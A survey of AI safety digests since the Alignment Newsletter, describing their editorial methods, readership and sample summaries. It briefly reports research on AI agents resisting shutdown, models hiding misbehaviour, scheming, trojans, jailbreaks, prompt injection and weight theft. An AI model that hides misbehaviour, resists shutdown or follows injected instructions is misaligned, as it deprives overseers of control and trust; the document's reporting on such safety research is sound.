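# AI safety newsletters and weekly digests after the Alignment Newsletter

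## What the Alignment Newsletter did, and how it ended

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Work on it appears in conference papers, company reports, blog posts and forum threads, and one person can't read all that comes out each week. A digest is a regular publication, sent by email or posted on a forum, that briefly reports selected recent work or events. Rohin Shah's digest, the Alignment Newsletter (AN), ran to 173 issues between April 2018 and July 2022, and in 2019 Shah thought that nearly everyone in the field was reading it. Other digests appeared alongside and after it, some for researchers and some for the general public.

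The newsletter took its name from AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. In 2018 a researcher who wanted to follow this problem had to read both academic machine-learning papers and blog posts. Much of the conceptual work appeared on LessWrong, a community blog about good reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research that opened in 2018. Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, read both the papers and the posts. He later became a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

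The newsletter grew out of a proposal at a CHAI seminar that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to each other. Shah already collected and summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the whole job. He ran the newsletter inside CHAI for a little under two months, changing the format as he went, and sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. His *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) is the fullest account of how he worked and why.

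### How Shah made an issue

Shah wanted readers to think of him as the keeper of a large spreadsheet of alignment papers who happened to email out a list of changes every week. The newsletter was produced in much this way. Each paper or post had an entry with a category, a summary, the summarizer's name and, often, an opinion. A script turned the new entries into an email and stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary.

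The spreadsheet was public, and Shah suggested several uses for it. Someone starting a literature review could read the summaries in the relevant category to decide which papers to read in full. Someone who came across an unfamiliar paper could search for its title first. Searching for a concept was most useful for ideas from outside academia, which Google Scholar covers badly. Shah used the spreadsheet himself a couple of times a week, often to check what he had thought of a paper. He acknowledged that it held little from before 2018 and that he often left out good work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, because he found it hard to understand.

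Issues opened with highlights, followed by alignment research sorted by topic, other progress in AI, and news, which was mostly job adverts and application deadlines. Shah's test for a highlight was whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading the piece. For example, he said a paper full of practical tips for training a model on human feedback might be very important but not make the highlights, because most alignment researchers did not work with such models.

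Shah kept his summary of a paper separate from his opinion of it. The summary contained what the paper's authors would agree with, and his own views went under a heading such as "Rohin's opinion". He left minor claims he thought were wrong out of the summary. If he thought the central claim was wrong, he still reported it there and usually stated his disagreement in the opinion. By 2021 he was often sending both passages to the authors for comment before publication.

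The last issue has a good example, a summary of work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind on how to spend a fixed training budget; the text accompanies the audio version on the Alignment Newsletter Podcast. The cost of training a language model, counted in arithmetic operations, grows with the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and with the amount of training text D. For a budget C, Shah wrote the best choices as

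N = k_N · C^a and D = k_D · C^b,

where k_N and k_D are constants. Since C is proportional to N times D, the exponents a and b must add up to 1. He then described the estimation method he liked best. The researchers fix a budget and train models of several sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows. They plot the final prediction error against model size and fit a parabola, whose lowest point gives the best size for that budget. Repeating this for other budgets gives a = 0.49, and two other methods gave 0.5 and 0.46. An earlier study had put a at 0.74. The practical difference is large. With ten times the computation, the new result recommends a model 3.2 times larger trained on 3.2 times as much text, where the old one recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text.

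In the opinion, Shah turned to forecasts of when very powerful AI might arrive. He argued that anyone who simply extrapolates progress should now expect it sooner, because the same computation produces a better model. Under "biological anchors", a forecasting framework that assumes a model of a certain size and estimates the computation needed to train it, the result instead implies a later arrival, since a model of any given size now needs more text and therefore more computation. Shah thought it was less clear whether the assumed size should change too, and he left that question open.

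This is critical synthesis, in which the writer judges how far a result supports a claim and explains how it bears on earlier work. In AN it was rarely hostile. Shah compared a finding about training budgets with an older finding and a forecasting model, and showed that the newer finding's effect on forecasts depends on the forecaster's method.

In the same entry, Shah mistakenly wrote that existing models were "overtrained". His own figures show that they were undertrained, with too many parameters for the amount of text they had learned from. The word "overtrained" remains in the podcast's copy of the issue.

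### Readers and hours

By 5 April 2019 AN had 889 subscribers. Just over 50% of them opened a typical issue, and 10 to 15% clicked a link in it. Two years later Shah counted 2,443 subscribers, with an average open rate of about 39% and a click rate of about 4%. He wasn't worried about the lower percentages, because the number of people opening an issue had roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950. He also thought that longer summaries gave readers less reason to click through to the original. By May 2022 the list had passed 2,600, according to the *Alignment Newsletter* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

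Shah did not know who most of the 889 subscribers were. He estimated in 2019 that researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy would make up only 100 to 200 of them, even if most of those researchers had signed up. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no public sign of interest in the subject, and he could not easily find another five. This surprised him, since he wrote for specialists and used their jargon without explaining it.

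Each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work. Shah did about 15 of those hours, and Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who joined as contributors in the autumn of 2018, did the rest. Hendrycks later started his own digest. Over the first year Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on AN, roughly half of which he would have spent reading and summarising papers anyway. The other 300 to 400 hours were about as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the writing and talks.

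Shah thought the newsletter had been worthwhile, but without much confidence. He judged that the gain in reputation for himself and CHAI would not have justified the time. His case for it rested on helping researchers follow work outside their specialism, and he had little evidence that it did this beyond people's thanks.

In September 2019, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* announced that contributors could now be paid, that eight people were actively writing summaries and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. The new contributors brought AN back to a weekly schedule after a summer of fortnightly issues. By the spring of 2021, nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped and the others wrote only occasionally, so Shah was again producing most of the content. He did not regard this as a failure, because by then he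 wanted a different kind of newsletter.

### Advertisements and explanations

Shah described the change in 2021 by distinguishing two kinds of summary. An advertisement states a paper's problem and result so that readers can decide whether to read it. An explanation also conveys the ideas that produce the result, unpacking jargon and giving examples, so that readers can learn the main insight without opening the paper. The Hoffmann entry is an explanation, but it would be an advertisement if it gave only the advice to scale parameters and text equally.

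In 2018 Shah mostly wrote advertisements, because he wanted to tell colleagues what to read. Over the next three years he moved towards explanations, and for a few topics he devoted a whole issue to one piece of work. In September 2021, for example, he spent a full issue explaining Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, a mathematical theory of cause and time. He built the explanation up from an example menu of six foods and drinks that can be sorted by temperature or by first letter. He warned at the start that he had taken more liberties than usual and that Garrabrant may not agree with his reading.

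As the summaries got longer, the newsletter carried fewer of them. In 2019 Shah had worried that the field was becoming too large for him to cover, and readers suggested solutions. Under the EA Forum copy of the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, one commenter proposed setting up a small publishing organisation and thought that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. Shah replied that working on it full-time would roughly double its length, and that people already didn't read all of it. He added that most of his time went to reading and summarising, since he could decide whether to include an item in about five minutes.

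Shah eventually solved this by choosing papers more narrowly. His views on alignment had settled soon after the first year, and he increasingly picked papers that he thought were important given those views. In 2021 he told readers that other researchers would pick quite a different set, that AN had become a weaker guide to the field as a whole, and that nobody should treat inclusion as an evaluation of someone's work. He also wanted each item to present something new, with decent evidence behind it, so he would usually leave out a replication of an earlier result. That is a real limitation in a publication meant to help researchers judge what to believe, because a replication is often the best evidence on whether an earlier claim was sound.

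### Opinions without strong criticism

In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah called opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter". He argued that people who write papers believe their ideas matter, and that many papers are written to impress. A researcher who had no part in the work can put the result in context for readers further from it. He conceded that he couldn't do this for his own papers, and saw no easy solution.

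Readers valued the opinions, though perhaps less than Shah did. In a survey he ran in 2021, respondents rated AN's regular summaries an average of 4.27 on a five-point scale and its opinions 3.95. Issues devoted to a single topic came last at 3.88. The survey had 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate, and a disproportionate share came from people in the field, so small differences between the ratings are not reliable. The results do suggest that many readers valued the summaries at least as much as the opinions.

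The verdicts were also milder than Shah's actual views, because from the start he kept strong criticism of particular pieces of research out of the public newsletter. His first reason was that such criticism tended to be wrong. When a paper left him with a negative impression, he put the chance that talking to its authors would improve his opinion at about 90%. He expected the same for any summariser, because authors know more about why an approach might work than they manage to write down. The 90% figure is his own estimate and isn't based on a count of cases. It also doesn't measure how much his opinion would improve, or whether it would improve for good reasons, since authors are advocates for their work.

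His second reason concerned information cascades, in which a belief spreads because people see others hold it, without checking the evidence themselves. If most of a small field reads the same newsletter, a harsh verdict in it could become the common opinion of a paper that few have read. Shah responded by giving space to views he disagreed with and summarising them as well as he could. His third reason was that he did not want to alienate people, whether or not the criticism was accurate.

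Shah's script produced two versions of each issue, one for CHAI and one for everyone else, and removed the strong critiques from the public version.

Shah conceded that the policy had two drawbacks. A writer who doesn't state everything he believes is more likely to leave a false impression, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress, because it exposes confusion. He accepted the first drawback, but replied to the second that the progress could happen elsewhere, in forum comments, emails and conversation. That works well for people who take part in those discussions but does little for students and outsiders who knew the field mainly through AN, and by his own estimate people outside the field made up most of the list.

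Readers who commented in 2019 mostly took Shah's side. One thought it sensible for a newsletter to avoid strong negative opinions, but said he felt less urgency to correct anything when there was nothing provocative to answer. Shah had been puzzled by how few comments he received, perhaps one on the content every three or four weeks. Comments remained rare. His index page on the Alignment Forum, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), shows none there under roughly 110 of the 173 issues, including the one with the "overtrained" slip. The main exception is issue 80, with 75 comments. Its title suggests that AI risk might be solved without extra effort from the people most worried about it, a claim many readers of the forum would have wanted to dispute.

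Another commenter thought the danger of cascades was very low because Shah marked his opinions so clearly as his own. The commenter also suggested having two contributors write separate opinions on the same paper, which would show readers at a glance that informed people disagreed. Shah said the marking was the main reason he was not too worried, but he doubted that it was enough. He pointed out that people also believe journalists uncritically, and said his concern was with researchers reading about areas other than their own. As evidence against his own influence, he noted that AN had repeatedly carried his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, yet that picture remained common among researchers.

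In AN, Shah published careful accounts of papers, followed by signed and usually friendly judgements of what they meant. A later digest falls short of that standard if it drops the judgement or hides who made it. AN was never a record of open criticism, so it would be unfair to fault later digests for being polite about weak papers.

AN also covered subjects outside technical research. Its issue titles mention regulatory markets and international standards (issue 55), AI policy and governance (issue 61) and the proper task of AI governance research (issue 138). As with machine learning, Shah summarised other people's arguments on these subjects and gave his own opinion of them.

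### The end

In 2019 Shah treated AN as a rolling three-month commitment. If he decided to give it up, he would keep writing for three more months while people worked out what should follow. He believed that projects that start and fizzle out make readers less willing to try the next one.

The actual end was less orderly. The podcast version of issue 171, on the disagreement between "optimists" and "pessimists" about alignment, came out on 23 January 2022. No issue followed for more than five months. In issue 172, whose podcast version is dated 5 July, Shah apologised for the gap and wrote that he had been very busy and, realistically, also "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to resume but would not promise a weekly schedule. The issue contained no research summaries, only announcements and job adverts whose deadlines had not yet passed.

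Issue 173 followed, with a podcast date of 21 July 2022. It was a full issue in the usual format, on recent language-model results from DeepMind, and Shah did not present it as the last. His index lists no later issue. He had given tiredness and lack of time as reasons for the gap before July, when he still intended to continue. The same reasons plausibly explain why the newsletter ended, but this is an inference. By then the work depended almost entirely on him, and no contributor was in a position to take it over.

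AN's strengths and gaps suggest five questions to ask of each digest that came alongside it or later:

- **What does it select?** Papers, forum posts, product launches and new laws compete for the same space. The lead story, meaning the item named first in an issue's title, gives a rough indication of what the writer puts first.
- **Does it explain methods?** After a good explanation, a reader can say how the researchers got their result as well as what it was.
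- **Does it give a marked judgement?** Readers need to be able to tell the digest writer's view from the view of the people who did the work.
- **Does it connect new work to old?** A result that looks striking alone may repeat, refine or contradict something from two years earlier.
- **Can readers search and correct its record?** An archive by date is of little help to someone who remembers an idea but not the week it appeared, and an error that nobody can easily report will stay where it is.

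## The ML Safety Newsletter

Dan Hendrycks, one of AN's contributors, published the first issue of the ML Safety Newsletter (MLSN) in October 2021, while AN was still running. He introduced it as a monthly newsletter on empirical safety research, which involves training or testing real models and measuring what happens. He wanted to make this research "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". He was writing for people who publish at the large machine-learning conferences and may never have read the Alignment Forum.

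That issue's first summary is about an image-recognition model. Its developers gave it a description of each picture built from a fixed set of learned symbols, in addition to the usual one based on pixels. After training on a standard set of photographs, the model reached 44.8% accuracy on cartoons, origami, toys and similar pictures, up from 33.0%. Hendrycks added that it was unclear why this worked so well. He summarised two more papers, including one on a truthfulness test called TruthfulQA, and gave twelve other pieces of work one line each.

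### What the aim brings in and leaves out

Hendrycks sorted the papers under four headings, which the website ML Safety defines by how they address hazards. Robustness is a system's ability to withstand hazards, such as inputs altered to fool it. Monitoring means detecting them, and includes work on anomalies and on behaviour hidden inside a model. Alignment, which was the whole subject of AN, reduces hazards that come from the model itself, such as dishonesty. Systemic safety, which Hendrycks called "external safety" in the first issue, covers the model's surroundings, including computer security and the quality of human decisions.

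This scheme includes many papers whose authors may not think of them as work on AI risk. The early issues cover many methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, defences for image classifiers, and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Agent foundations and the long conceptual arguments on LessWrong get almost no space.

Hendrycks gave a reason for such preferences in early 2024, in a comment under his LessWrong name, Dan H. He argued that AI security topics, such as hidden backdoors and resistance to attack, had proved more relevant to existential risk than the topics favoured by researchers from the effective altruism community. Among the latter he listed abstract research programmes such as decision theory, natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism. Security work is largely about extreme reliability. He thought models do not gain this just by getting larger, although they do gain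 most other things people want from them, such as a common-sense grasp of what people like. He wrote this more than two years after starting MLSN, so it may not describe his thinking in 2021, but it fits what he selected.

In the same comment he complained that the community pays far more attention to a research area when a paper attaches a scenario about artificial general intelligence to it. He preferred "microcosms", small present-day versions of a future problem. The word also appears in issue 7, in an item on trojans, which are flaws someone plants in a model to make it fail when a particular trigger is present. The writers present trojans as a current security concern and as a way to develop better monitoring for the future.

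The rule against conceptual work has exceptions. Issue 9 includes a summary of a paper arguing that natural selection will favor AI systems over humans, and a philosophy journal's call for papers. The writers say in that issue that MLSN normally covers empirical papers but that the field also needs conceptual and ethical insights.

### Nineteen issues in four and a half years

MLSN was meant to be monthly when it began in October 2021, but its statement of aims had dropped the word "monthly" by issue 3. By March 2026 it had reached issue 19, whereas a monthly schedule would have brought it to issue 54. It came out a little less than once every two months until issue 9 in April 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks leads, had just launched its AI Safety Newsletter (AISN) for a broader audience.

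Issue 10 followed around September 2023, since Hendrycks's list of posts as Dan H places it between issues 21 and 22 of AISN. Later issues were further apart. Reletter's directory page *ML Safety Newsletter*, which dates from about May 2026, lists issue 14 as a year old, so that issue came out around the middle of 2025. MLSN therefore published only four issues in roughly 21 months, an average of one every five months. Work on AISN probably explains the slowdown, since all of Hendrycks's EA Forum posts as Dan H between February and April 2024 are issues of AISN. But this is an inference from the dates, and other work could equally explain it.

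MLSN picked up its pace again in the second half of 2025, with issues appearing about every seven weeks from issue 15, in late summer, to issue 19. Alice Blair now writes the newsletter, according to her LessWrong profile, and Reletter lists her and Hendrycks as its authors. Blair's list of posts dates issue 17 to 19 November 2025, issue 18 to 20 January 2026 and issue 19 to 12 March 2026.

MLSN then seems to have stopped again. In June 2026, Blair's list showed no later issue, and no issue 20 has turned up since. The AI Safety Newsletter put out eight issues between 17 June and 29 September 2026, and Blair was among the named writers of two of them. MLSN has had long gaps before, so it may resume.

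### Four issues read closely

Issues 7, 9, 16 and 19 contain 22 summaries. In the table below, a summary counts as explaining the method if a reader could describe from it what the researchers did. It counts as naming a limitation if the MLSN writer points out something the work fails to do or establish. Some cases are borderline, so the last two columns are approximate.

| Issue | Summaries | Other papers, one line each | Explain the method | Name a limitation |
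|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 19 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Issue 7 comes closest to the Alignment Newsletter. One summary describes a method that tries to find what a language model treats as true, regardless of what it outputs. The method looks for a direction in the model's internal activity along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. It needs no examples labelled true or false, and its answers were on average 4% more accurate than those the model gave when asked directly. The writers compare it with a well-known 2016 paper that found a direction for gender in the numerical representations of words. They call the new work "an exciting step" but caution that the method isn't guaranteed to find what the model knows rather than a falsehood it might output, and that a more advanced model aware of the method could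 adapt to it.

The same issue includes a summary of a paper on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The researchers measured how such examples change the activity inside a model and found the changes strikingly similar to those from further training. In a few sentences of critical synthesis, the writers point out that the largest model tested had only 2.7 billion parameters. They also relate the result to an older worry on the alignment forums that models could develop "inner optimizers", processes inside a model that work towards some objective. They think the paper is some evidence for this but does not show that the whole model is a coherent optimizer.

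Other summaries in issue 7 are less thorough. One covers grokking, in which a model first memorises its training data and much later suddenly learns the general rule. It reports a researcher's finding that a small model does modular addition using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, but doesn't explain how these produce a sum or how the researcher worked this out. Another summary, on predicting viewers' emotions, describes a dataset of more than 80,000 videos but doesn't mention any weaknesses in it.

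In issue 9 the writers mostly report. They best explain the "tuned lens", a tool that shows how a language model's prediction of the next word changes from layer to layer. Researchers fit a simple mathematical transformation to the output of each intermediate layer, then feed the result into the model's own final step, which turns it into a prediction. The writers state a limitation most clearly when they cover a proposal for verifying large training runs. Chips in data centres would periodically log their memory, and developers would prove that permitted training methods had produced those logs. The writers note that the proposal assumes agreed standards for a safe training run, which did not exist. In an item on the security of language models connected to outside services, they list some of the threats described in the paper but don't indicate how likely any of them is.

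By issue 16, the newsletter had dropped the four headings and one-line lists, and it covered fewer papers in more detail. Each of the issue's three items has a one-sentence "TLDR", followed by an account of the work and a closing passage headed "Why This Matters". In the item on a study that removed hazardous material from training data, for instance, the writer describes the results as preliminary and from small models, and warns that the protection fails if an attacker later gives the model the missing information.

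The newsletter's one-sentence summaries can mislead. Issue 16 also covers Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests how well language models forecast events on Kalshi, a site where people bet on the future. The TLDR is that the models forecast "with accuracy similar to prediction markets", which is a stronger claim than the text supports. According to the text, most models beat the average human bettor on profit and on calibration (events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time), but all of them do worse than the best humans. Beating the average bettor is easier than matching the market, because a market price combines everyone's bets and is often more accurate than most individual bettors.

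Issue 19's explanation of an OpenAI experiment in training GPT-5 to confess is one of the best in the set. In a quarter of cases, the researchers had the model do its task and then report whether it had broken OpenAI's safety policy. A second model judged the report, and GPT-5 was rewarded only for the report's accuracy, whether or not it had broken the policy. Blair explains that if confessing led to punishment, training would favour models that hide their misbehaviour. She adds that the method will not catch all deception, especially by highly advanced systems. She also reports that every observed failure to confess came from confusion rather than concealment, but she does not explain how the researchers told the two apart, and the finding depends heavily on that distinction.

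The item on hacking agents in the same issue mostly reports a result. An AI agent called ARTEMIS, which cost $59 an hour, did better than nine of ten professional testers at finding weaknesses in a university's network. Blair usefully notes that most earlier tests used toy environments or compared AI systems with non-experts. She explains how the researchers scored the contest but says very little about how the agent works. The other two items cover disempowerment patterns in people's conversations with Claude and stealing a model's weights.

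### A summary beside its abstract

The summary of *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) in issue 15 shows what MLSN adds to a paper and what it leaves out. In the abstract, the researchers present 150 tasks for testing the safety of computer use agents, which are language models that operate a computer by reading screenshots or a structured description of the screen. The tasks build on OSWorld, an existing test environment, and cover deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and model misbehaviour. The researchers also argue that the safety of these agents has been largely overlooked.

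The MLSN writer drops that last claim, which mainly advertises the paper, and explains terms that the abstract leaves undefined, such as prompt injection, an instruction planted in the agent's surroundings (in an email, for instance) and meant to override the user's request. The most useful addition is the reason for scoring each agent both on whether it finishes its task and on whether it does harm. A very primitive agent would score well on a test of harm alone because it can't do much damage. Readers can apply the same reasoning to other safety benchmarks.

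The summary covers the results less well. Readers learn that leading agents "often engage in harmful behavior" and are vulnerable to simple attacks, but they aren't given rates, model names or a breakdown by type of harm. The summary also doesn't distinguish between agents that obey a user who wants to commit fraud and agents that cause harm when nobody asked for it, which are different problems. The writer changes the third category from "model misbehavior" to "misalignment" and defines it as an agent pursuing goals other than those it was set. An agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake has misbehaved without pursuing any such goal, so the new label makes the benchmark sound more relevant to worries about AI systems that have their own goals.

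In Shah's terms this is more than an advertisement, because it conveys the idea behind the test. A reader would still need to read the paper to judge how worrying the results are.

### The case for neutral summaries

MLSN has no equivalent of the "Rohin's opinion" heading, and more than half of the 22 summaries name no limitation. There are good reasons to write this way. A researcher who doubts the alignment community's assumptions can judge each paper by its measurements and ignore the rest. Specialists can judge results in their subject better than a digest writer can. Leaving out verdicts also avoids the information cascades Shah worried about, in which everyone adopts one person's verdict.

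There is little public evidence on whether the approach attracted the intended readers. On LessWrong, whose readers were never the intended audience, issues 17 to 19 each scored between 5 and 14 points and received three comments between them.

MLSN covers too many specialisms for any reader to be expert in all of them, which makes it hard to rely on readers' expertise. Someone who works on image classifiers has no special ability to judge a paper on what language models believe. If the writer mentions no weakness, that reader cannot tell whether the writer looked for one. The one-line items in the early issues make this worse, because a careful study and a careless one look the same in a single line. Including a paper also suggests to readers that it is good, whether or not the writer intends this.

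MLSN's sharper passages suggest that judgement would not put these readers off, since any machine-learning researcher would recognise the passages as ordinary scientific criticism. Issue 8 covers a study in which a language model wrote statements meant to win agreement across a group, and participants preferred them to statements written by people. The newsletter's writers note that the researchers don't seem to discuss whether the statements scored well merely because they were "watered down". In issue 10, the writers summarise an automatic method for getting past chatbots' safeguards, then warn readers about the defences that other researchers had already begun to propose. People who build a defence want it to look strong, so they have an incentive to test it with weak attacks, and many published defences had later failed for this reason.

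The "Why This Matters" passages come after the summary, where the Alignment Newsletter put its opinions, but they mostly explain why a subject is important rather than whether the result is sound. Issue 16 covers a collection of attacks against AI agents, which made models carry out between 20% and 70% of the harmful behaviours tested with a single attempt at each. The writer concludes that the models are "consistently and critically vulnerable". The issue reports that the researchers picked the 4,700 most broadly effective attacks out of 1.8 million, but it doesn't point out that the results therefore show what a well-equipped attacker could do and are weak evidence about a typical one.

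MLSN's most open disagreement with a source is in Issue 15, over the UK AI Security Institute's criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The Institute objected to anecdotes from unrealistic settings, missing control conditions, loose definitions and exaggerated conclusions. The MLSN writer accepts part of this, but defends describing models in terms of thoughts and intentions where a purely mechanical description would be long or unclear, and adds that researchers have limited control over how others interpret their work. Just before this, the writer reports two studies in which AI agents failed to switch to new goals or resisted being shut down, but doesn't discuss whether the Institute's criticisms apply to these studies, which a reader would want to know.

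### The Center for AI Safety's own papers

Hendrycks's own research papers often fit MLSN's subject. According to their title pages, he wrote or co-wrote at least four of the 15 papers summarised in issues 7 and 9: one on viewers' emotions, one on trojans that are harder to detect, one on a benchmark of unethical behaviour called MACHIAVELLI, and one on natural selection, which he wrote alone. Issue 10 summarises *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote with two colleagues at the Center.

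None of these summaries discloses the connection. The early issues rarely name a paper's authors or institutions, so the omission was probably a habit of format rather than an attempt to hide anything. The summary of the natural selection paper, for example, presents the argument sympathetically and raises no objections. The newsletter came from the author's own organisation, but readers still had to follow the link to find out who wrote the paper. Shah had admitted that he could not give an outsider's view of his own papers, but his readers knew which papers were his.

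The later format largely fixes this by naming institutions. In issue 19, Blair attributes the paper on stealing model weights to researchers from the Center for AI Safety, Georgia Tech and Penn. They studied a thief who can send only a little data out of a data centre unnoticed. Such a thief could compress the model so heavily that it loses much of its ability, then restore that ability after the theft with some further training. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the further training took 1 billion tokens (pieces of text), while training from scratch takes 7 trillion.

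Blair concludes that earlier analyses significantly underestimated how easy such a theft would be for someone with the computing power to do the repair. The most capable models have far more than 1.5 billion parameters, and she does not discuss whether the saving would hold for them. Issues 7 and 16 both include warnings about small models when the research comes from elsewhere. Across the four issues, one of the five summaries of papers known to involve Hendrycks or the Center mentions a limitation, compared with eight of the other 17. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

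## Paper digests by small teams and individual researchers

MLSN went months without an issue even though it had an organisation's backing. Over the same years, one small team and four individual researchers also ran paper digests. These are less well known than the Center for AI Safety's two newsletters, but some are more like Shah's Alignment Newsletter.

| Digest | Writer | Started | Newest known issue | Posts |
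|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Updates, later the Apart Newsletter | Apart Research | September 2022 | Late April 2023 | 31 |
| Alignment papers roundup | Quintin Pope | September 2022 | July 2023 | 5 |
| AI Safety Takes | Daniel Paleka | About 2022 | About late 2025 | 35 |
| AI Safety at the Frontier | Johannes Gasteiger | About 2024 | January 2026 | 29 |
| AI Safety Papers | Xerxes Dotiwalla | About 2024 | Spring 2026 | 62 |

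The last column counts everything posted under a title, including essays and notices, so it overstates the number of true digests in some rows.

### Apart Research's weekly updates

Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and supports new researchers, began its ML Safety Updates in early September 2022 as weekly YouTube videos of four to six minutes. On 20 October it added a podcast and a written newsletter. It said the field needed another digest because alignment research had grown quickly and a lot of relevant work, on subjects such as cybersecurity and legislation, never reached the forums that alignment researchers read.

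The team listed existing digests and similar resources, including MLSN, Pope's roundups, Rob Miles's explanatory videos, Scott Alexander's occasional posts on alignment, and a jobs and courses newsletter with over 1,000 subscribers. It concluded that all of them either were biased towards particular topics or had fallen out of date in the past year.

The team's survey overstated how often some newsletters came out. The team described MLSN as monthly, when it was coming out less than once every two months, and Pope's roundups as roughly weekly, when he had just published his last one for nine months. The team also thought that existing newsletters focused on examining theory in depth, which is a poor description of MLSN. Its main point was still reasonable, because Shah had sent his last issue three months earlier and nobody was offering a short weekly overview of the whole field.

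Apart named four risks in its own project. It might misrepresent someone's research because of the weekly deadline. Summarising work within the existing paradigm might discourage new ideas. A poor portrayal of AI safety might put off machine-learning researchers and public bodies. If Apart stopped publishing, the memory of its newsletter might deter others from starting a replacement. To reduce these risks, the team linked to its working manuscript so that anyone could comment on it, and said it would not ignore an article just because forum users had given it a low score. It also promised that if it stopped, it would announce this publicly and call for others to take over.

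The newsletter lasted less than eight months. Apart Research's *Apart Newsletter #28* is undated, but it describes models released at the start of April 2023 as three weeks old, which puts it in late April. It opens by introducing another week of notes and closes with an invitation to a hackathon on 26 May, without a farewell. About three years later, Reletter's directory page *Apart Research* still listed it as the newest issue.

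Subscribers got no notice of the closure in the newsletter, though Apart may have announced it elsewhere. The closure also seems unplanned, since the team had launched a Spanish edition only a few weeks earlier. It is hard to say whether the lapsed newsletter deterred a successor, but any such effect did not last long, since Gasteiger and Dotiwalla started their digests roughly a year later.

### Katja Grace's counterarguments in four minutes

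The issue of 20 October 2022 opens with an essay by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who disputes the usual argument that superhuman AI would be an existential risk. The Apart writers divide that argument into three claims and list Grace's replies under each: the systems will pursue goals, those goals will be bad, and the systems will overpower humans.

On the first claim, Grace replies that a highly capable system might be a "pseudo-agent" that meets a range of sub-goals without maximising anything, and that only a very strong kind of goal-directedness would be dangerous. On the second, she suggests that AI systems could learn human values from data, much as image generators learn that faces have noses. Systems might also learn short-term goals, which would give them little reason to seek power. On the third, she says that AI systems would need people's trust before they could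 take over critical infrastructure, and that they might not outperform humans and AI working together. The writers summarise 13 replies in three short paragraphs.

This is fair coverage for its length. A reader who had met only the case for alarm would learn that an informed researcher disputes each step of it. The compression does weaken the argument about intelligence, though. The writers report that a genius in the Stone Age would find it much harder to reach space than a person of average intelligence today, and conclude that intelligence is more nuanced than people assume. The example better supports the claim that human power comes largely from accumulated knowledge and tools. The difference matters because an AI system could have access to both.

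The writers recommend Eric Drexler's report on Comprehensive AI Services, in which he expects many capable but specialised systems to arrive before any single general one. They also mention a response by Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who think the evidence points to large differences between AI systems and humans, but they give it only two sentences and don't match it to Grace's particular arguments. They don't say which of Grace's 13 replies are strong. Their only verdict in this part of the issue is in the next item, where they call a forum author's arguments for human-level AI within 20 years "convincing" without giving a reason.

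Later issues have the same strengths and weaknesses. In April 2023, the writers described an exchange about Othello-GPT, a small language model that makes legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers had been unable to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity with a weighted sum, which counted against a common theory of how neural networks store information. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, then showed that a weighted sum works if the features are interpreted differently. The writers explained why Nanda's result restored support for the theory, but not what the new interpretation was.

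Another April issue covers the proposal for verifying large training runs that MLSN summarised in the same month. The Apart writers explain the steps more clearly than MLSN did. Manufacturers would install software on the chips to log a model's weights, inspectors would check the logs, and governments would track the chips so that none were left out of the scheme. The Apart writers add that inspectors could then easily see whether anyone had broken the rules, which MLSN's writers had noted did not exist yet.

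### Quintin Pope's roundups

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope posted his first roundup on 10 September 2022. He said he would spend relatively little effort on summaries compared with the Alignment Newsletter. He would link to each paper, copy its abstract and sometimes add his thoughts on how it related to alignment, which he hoped would let him keep to a weekly schedule. In effect, he dropped the summaries, which took the most time in Shah's format, and kept the opinions. All ten papers in the first roundup have a passage headed "My opinion".

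One of these opinions concerns a dispute about why neural networks work well on data they have not seen. Very many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, but some generalise much better than others. One group of researchers had argued that the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, has little bias towards any of these solutions, so the result resembles a random pick. Pope presented a newer paper as contradicting this. The paper uses methods from statistical physics to study simplified networks and finds that efficient algorithms reach rare, "atypical" solutions that generalise better than the far more common typical ones.

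The question matters for alignment because Pope suspected that events early in training strongly affect what a model becomes. If the training method itself favors some outcomes over others, researchers may be able to use that. His opinion is three sentences long, but it explains which earlier claim is in doubt and why. He doesn't mention that the mathematical results concern simplified networks, although the abstract he copied does. His choice of papers also reflects his interests. Three of the other nine are about the order in which networks learn things, and he says he included one of them to balance the other two, which focus on images.

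Pope published four roundups in 30 days, then none until 23 July 2023, when he restarted the series with funding from Cavendish Labs and a Lightspeed grant. The new issue is one of the best examples of critical synthesis in these digests. It covers grokking, the delayed shift from memorising to generalising, which MLSN had discussed in issue 7.

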